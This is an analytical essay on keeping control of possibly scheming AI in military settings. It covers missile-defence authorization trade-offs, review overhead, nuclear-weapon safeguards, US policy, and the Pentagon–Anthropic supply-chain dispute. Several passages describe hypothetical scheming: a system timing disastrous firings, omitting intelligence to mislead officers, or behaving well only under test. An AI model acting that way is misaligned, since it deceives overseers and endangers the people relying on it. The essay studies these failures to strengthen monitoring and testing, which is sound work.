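Suppose a base has 20 seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but a person needs 60 seconds to review the decision to fire, so the review would finish too late to stop the missile. The commander can authorize the defence system in advance to fire without review, limit what it can fire at, or keep the review and accept the loss.

The figures in this example are illustrative. Each day there is a 1% chance of an attack that would do $100 million of damage, so the expected damage is $1 million a day. If the commander lets the system fire without restrictions, it stops 90% of attacks but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of shooting down an airliner or starting a wider conflict, at a cost of $5 billion. If the commander lets it fire only at low, fast objects heading straight for the base, it stops 80% of attacks and makes a tenth as many of those mistakes.

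| The commander's choice | Damage prevented per day | Expected harm from mistakes per day | Net benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the review and accept the loss | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Authorize in advance, without limits | $900,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Authorize in advance, with narrow limits | $800,000 | $50,000 | $750,000 |

Narrow limits also help if the system might be scheming. A scheming system could wait to fire until it would do the most harm, so its disastrous firings would not occur at a steady rate. Suppose the true chance of a disastrous firing is ten times higher than the commander thinks. The system without limits then does $4.1 million more harm than good each day, while the one with narrow limits still does $300,000 more good than harm. The limits only help if the system can't change them.

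The base could also gain time by detecting the missile earlier. If the missile travels at one kilometre per second, the extra 40 seconds needed for a review would require sensors that detect it 40 kilometres further away. The army would spend money on radar equipment instead of losing bases, and the sensors would count as control overhead if it bought them to allow time for the review.

Armies have long faced this choice. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar on its own from the early 1990s, according to Just Security. A person still decides where and when to launch such a weapon. Advance authorization lets people review an attack before it starts, when there is time, but they must judge situations that haven't happened yet.

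### Planning, supplies and intelligence

Most military work leaves hours or days for review. If a headquarters takes 72 hours to plan an operation, a two-hour check of an AI system's plan adds less than 3%. If AI cuts the planning time to six hours, the same check adds a third, and commanders will be much more tempted to skip it. But troops and supplies still have to travel, and if that takes five days, the check adds less than 2% to the total time of the operation.

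The number of decisions may be a bigger problem than the time each one takes. If AI systems proposed 1,000 targets a day and each needed half an hour of review, an army would need about 63 reviewers. A large army can find 63 people more easily than a 100-person company can. But even the US Defense Department, with three million military and civilian personnel, would find 10,000 proposals a day much harder to review, because it would need about 625 people who understood targeting and stayed alert.

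Reviewing this slower work is also more useful than it may seem. An AI system that summarizes intelligence or allocates spare parts influences thousands of later decisions. If it were scheming, it could leave one report out of a summary and lead a careful officer to approve the wrong attack. Fast weapons depend on slow work too, such as preparing the data that a missile defence uses to recognize missiles. People can check that data thoroughly beforehand without slowing the response.

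The Pentagon does not seem to be keeping the two kinds of work far apart. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) announced Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

### Why commanders might keep control anyway

Commanders have a strong reason of their own to want control, because a force that might not obey is useless and possibly dangerous to its own side. An army has more to lose than a company does by dropping control, since a company can leave outsiders to bear most of the harm from its failures, while an army bears much of the harm itself if its weapons turn on it. Armies also accept many rules that slow them down, such as checking whether an aircraft is friendly before firing at it.

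Some militaries already use AI less freely than they could. Altius drones, made by the American weapons company Anduril, can apparently carry out a whole mission on their own. A human operator still had to decide whether to attack, though, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security. But restrictions like this often exist because the technology has weaknesses, so armies may relax them as it improves.

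Nuclear weapons are a better precedent, because the safeguards on them have lasted for decades. In late 1960, members of Congress visited NATO bases and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe. A locked weapon won't work until someone enters a code held by higher authorities. The United States also has a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or launch one alone, in case vetting has missed someone untrustworthy.

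The two-person rule roughly doubles the staff needed for a job. A post that five people can run day and night in shifts needs ten under the rule. Code locks on weapons also cost money, but commanders worried more that a code would arrive late or that an attack would destroy the headquarters that held it. They needed weapons that would always work on a lawful order, and every lock added a way for a weapon to fail.

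The Air Force's bomber and missile commanders resisted the locks, and American missile submarines had nothing comparable until the 1990s, partly because it is hard to get a message to a submerged submarine. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that Air Force commanders had set the launch codes for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, which would have made the locks pointless. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, the commanders whose launches the locks could have delayed removed a safeguard that their civilian superiors believed was in place.

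In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, each promised to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The agreement did not provide for inspections, but each country benefited from the other's safeguards because it was the likely target of an accidental launch. Governments have a similar interest in one another's control of AI, because a scheming system that escaped one army's control could threaten every country.

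The comparison is too favourable to AI control in other ways. Presidents wanted locks on nuclear weapons partly to strengthen their own authority over the armed forces. A small delay from a lock also rarely matters, because there are few nuclear weapons and nobody has used one in war since 1945. AI agents would be working all day, and a monitor would slow every action it checked. AI controls would also have to keep up with agents that become more capable every few months, a problem that locks on bombs don't have.

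### What American policy requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the appropriate level depends on the situation.

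CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required a demanding review by senior officials, with exemptions for some weapons, including cyber weapons. The directive didn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revised directive made the review clearer without adding major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and noted that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA.

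The Pentagon has since given more priority to speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, so he may not have had scheming in mind. But the Department of War also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. The department wants to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test whether existing safeguards still work on them.

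*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine, which concerns future systems.

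Pressure for speed is growing. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the military will test these systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* says the command is about a year away.

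Removing duplicate reviews speeds up approval and reduces overhead without weakening safeguards. Two days earlier, Hegseth had signed a memo on defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that it keeps legal and safety reviews, but asks for legal reviews of weapons to be finished within 10 days and stops each service from repeating a safety review that another has done. The rules on when troops may use the defences did not change. However, the memo allows a new safety review only if a material change creates new risk. A new AI model could behave quite differently inside an otherwise identical weapon, so someone will have to decide whether swapping the model counts as such a change.

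### Judgment over force and control of the system

These rules mostly concern whether a person decides to use force, which is a different problem from controlling a system that might be scheming. If an officer studies and approves every attack, but a scheming AI system chose which evidence the officer saw, the officer has exercised human judgment and control has still failed. A missile defence that fires automatically may involve no human judgment at that moment, but it is well controlled if it physically can't aim at anything except incoming missiles.

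The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, comes closest to requiring AI control. It requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when necessary. It also orders standard methods for testing AI. An agency could use these requirements to justify spending on monitoring for scheming. But the memorandum doesn't mention systems that hide their aims or behave well only during tests, so an agency could also comply by checking only for ordinary malfunctions and enemy attacks.

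The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year. An update could close some of this gap by requiring tests that treat the AI system itself as the suspected enemy. But Just Security points out that the directive's focus on individual weapons may be out of date, because AI agents increasingly do the planning before anyone aims a weapon.

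Another of the memorandum's requirements could make control harder. Agencies must make sure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or significantly change an AI system the military depends on. This protects soldiers if a supplier withdraws its product mid-battle or an enemy takes over the supplier. But if a developer discovered that its model was scheming, it would need the government's approval to switch off the military's copies.

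### The Pentagon and Anthropic

That requirement followed a dispute over how far a supplier may restrict military use of its AI. The January strategy called for every new AI contract to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military already used for intelligence analysis and planning, refused to drop its restrictions on two uses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) identified these as mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that such weapons might eventually be necessary, but that current AI was not reliable enough for them. He also reported that the Pentagon had threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a "supply chain risk" and force it to remove the restrictions.

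DW quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as writing that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military. The two sides still disagreed about whether a private company could write limits on these uses into a contract.

In March, Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law behind that designation defines the risk more broadly and doesn't require hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain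 Under FASCSA* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

The case shows that the military can blacklist a supplier whose limits it finds inconvenient. It doesn't show that the Pentagon rejects AI control, because neither restriction was a safeguard against scheming. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports the company's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Other developers may now hesitate to insist on monitoring or restrictions that would make their models slower or more likely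 to stop.

The court's majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. According to Mondaq, it found that the way Anthropic trained Claude could interfere with operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. This is a good argument for AI control, because any supplier's training might lead a model to do something its operators don't want. The Pentagon responded by excluding Anthropic, but it will need some way to monitor the models it uses instead.

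### Evidence that control survives

Official promises to keep people in charge are weak evidence, since they rarely concern scheming and require no sacrifice in peacetime. Stronger evidence would be the Pentagon delaying a new model beyond its 30-day target because the model had failed a control test, and using an older one in the meantime. The Barrier Removal Board's decisions would also be evidence. If the board mostly waives duplicate paperwork, control may be surviving quite well, but if it often waives testing for agents with broad access to military networks, control is weakening.

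Exercises could measure control more directly. A test team could plant sabotage in an AI system's military plans, much as Chan and colleagues propose for AI research, without warning the officers who rely on them. The exercise should reproduce the pace and confusion of war. If officers caught 18 of 20 sabotaged plans when they had a day per plan, but only 9 when they had an hour, the army would know roughly how much safety it gave up for the extra speed.

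The best evidence would come from a real conflict in which an army kept a safeguard that put it at a disadvantage, while its enemy had none. Peacetime restraint is weaker evidence, just as OpenAI's pauses were weaker evidence because Anthropic had slowed down too. Most of this evidence would be secret, but governments could release some of it safely. An inspector general with access to the records could publish how many tests the Pentagon waived and what share of the planted sabotage its officers caught, without describing any weapons.
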